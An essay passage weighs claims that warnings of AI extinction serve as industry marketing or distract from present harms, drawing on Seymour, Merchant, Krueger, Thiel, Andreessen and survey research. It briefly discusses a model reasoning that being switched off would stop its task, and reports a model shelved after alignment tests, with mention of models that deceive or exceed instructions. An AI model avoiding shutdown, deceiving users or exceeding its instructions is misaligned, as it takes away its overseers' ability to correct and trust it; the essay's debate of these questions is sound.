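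On this account, critics who describe AI as uniquely dangerous help companies sell it. Doctorow imagines Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic pitching Gulf investors by pointing to critics who agree that the two companies are building something extraordinary. He prefers to call AI an ordinary technology, like a plugin for a word processor. He opposes a moratorium and wants war-crimes tribunals for people who bomb hospitals, whether or not they used a computer to pick the target.

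The point about war crimes is right however capable AI becomes. The plugin comparison is much weaker, since current models can carry out long and difficult projects with little supervision. Doctorow's financial argument doesn't depend on that comparison, because a technology can be a bubble and still change the world, as happened with railways in the 1840s.

He is less careful about longtermism. He calls it solipsistic because, in his account, longtermists ignore living people in favour of 10^53 artificial ones who may someday exist on a dismantled Venus. But solipsism is the belief that nobody else is real, and longtermists, if anything, make the opposite mistake by counting people who may never exist. The charge fits better when he turns to Musk, who calls other people NPCs, the background characters in video games.

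### Does doom talk sell AI?

Critics of AI doom often treat two claims as one. They say that talk of extinction advertises AI by exaggerating its power, and that it draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. Garrison Lovely reports in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a Jacobin article, that researchers who study AI's present harms frequently argue both. Either claim could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

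Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warnings of AI doom work as advertising for the industry. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In his account, a machine that could kill everyone must be immensely powerful, so investors should want a share in it. The danger even becomes a reason to build it, so that conscientious people get there before unscrupulous ones. Seymour accuses no one of lying and accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Their sincerity doesn't answer his argument, because it is about how the warnings benefit the industry.

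Seymour also thinks the danger is imaginary. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may describe its regular behaviour as a goal, but in his view they are wrong to treat that description as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. However, a faulty thermostat can overheat a house without wanting anything. A program that looks for ways to finish a task may likewise work out that it can't finish if someone turns it off, without needing an inner life or a new goal. Experiments, rather than a definition of "goal", are needed to find out how often trained models reason this way.

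In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, Brian Merchant (2026) recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy admitted to inventing the term "artificial intelligence" to get money for a summer study in 1956, after a duller proposal had failed. Merchant argues that the extinction story now positions OpenAI and Anthropic to make enormous profits, since only they seem able to handle the danger. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, goes further and uses the TESCREAL critique to argue that the warnings conceal reactionary political aims.

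The history of the fear of AI doom suggests that companies did not invent it. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that the theory of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false" because the worry is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Krueger grants that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, so companies may still have found the fear useful.

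Two of the best-known AI investors are furious about doom talk, which they ought to welcome if it were simply good for them. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, Thiel said that a modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples were the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, according to RealClearReligion's *Thiel’s ‘Antichrist’ Obsession* (2025). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes the Antichrist of Thiel's theory as a regulator of technology and the climate. Yet The Intercept had listed Thiel among longtermism's admirers, and he gave money to Yudkowsky's institute in its early years.

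Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) lists "existential risk" as one of the names for a campaign against technology and says that slowing AI down will cause deaths. Donald Trump is on the same side, and told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Some powerful people therefore spread the fear of AI while others, including the president, are trying to eliminate it. A warning about AI can help one company raise money but also lead to regulation that would hurt the whole industry.

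That risk is real. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. Reason complained in November that it would criminalise existing AI. The bill has not passed, but advertising rarely leads legislators to try to outlaw the product, which makes it harder to explain warnings of AI doom as marketing.

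OpenAI has also accepted a setback. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, due out in October, after it did badly in alignment tests. This is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. It also released a successor in November.

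### Does it distract from present harms?

The summary above Seymour's article says that the extinction fantasy "distracts from the real damage AI is already doing". That is plausible, since newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the idea in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. They were still more concerned about these present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments measured opinions just after reading, so they can't show what happens to newspaper coverage or a parliamentary timetable over several years.

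Sanders is slight evidence against the claim, because he campaigns about superintelligence, data centres and AI's effects on jobs. Worries about superintelligence and about present harms often call for the same measures, such as outside testing and legal liability. They conflict when a government must choose what to put in a single bill, or when a company offers research on distant dangers instead of protecting workers now. A critic who showed this happening would have a much stronger case than one who inferred it from headlines.

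Some left-wing critics think the whole approach is a mistake. Blix and Glimmer argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that calling doomerism advertising, or AI a scam, falls "woefully short" at a time when big technology companies have allied with the far right and AI threatens people's jobs. This is a useful correction, because people who say that AI barely works will find it harder to explain why anyone should fear what employers and governments do with it.

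### Why a motive does not settle the matter

Drug companies profit from warnings about measles, and measles is still dangerous. What a motive changes is how much a warning is worth as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then hears the head of an AI company say that it might. If he would say so with 90 per cent probability whether or not the danger was real, the warning is worthless and the estimate stays at 5 per cent. If he would say it with 90 per cent probability when the danger was real and 60 per cent when it was not, the estimate rises to about 7 per cent:

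(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.073

A self-interested warning is weak evidence of danger. It would be evidence of safety only if the person giving it were more likely to do so when there was no danger, and nobody in this dispute has shown that.

The argument from motive also works for opponents of AI regulation. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen wrote that some AI executives exaggerate the danger because regulation would protect them from competitors. Unlike Seymour and Merchant, he concluded that governments should leave AI companies alone, and he invests in those companies. If a profit motive discredits Amodei's warnings, it also discredits Andreessen's reassurances, so readers have to judge the danger from the technical evidence.

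Motive matters more when judging the remedies. "This technology could kill everyone" and "so we should be the ones to build it" are separate claims, and the second is worth a great deal of money to the people who make it. Duncan's history of the rationalists is useful here because it examines whether a community that now asks for public trust has earned it. A government can take the warnings seriously and still refuse to let the companies judge the results of their own safety tests.
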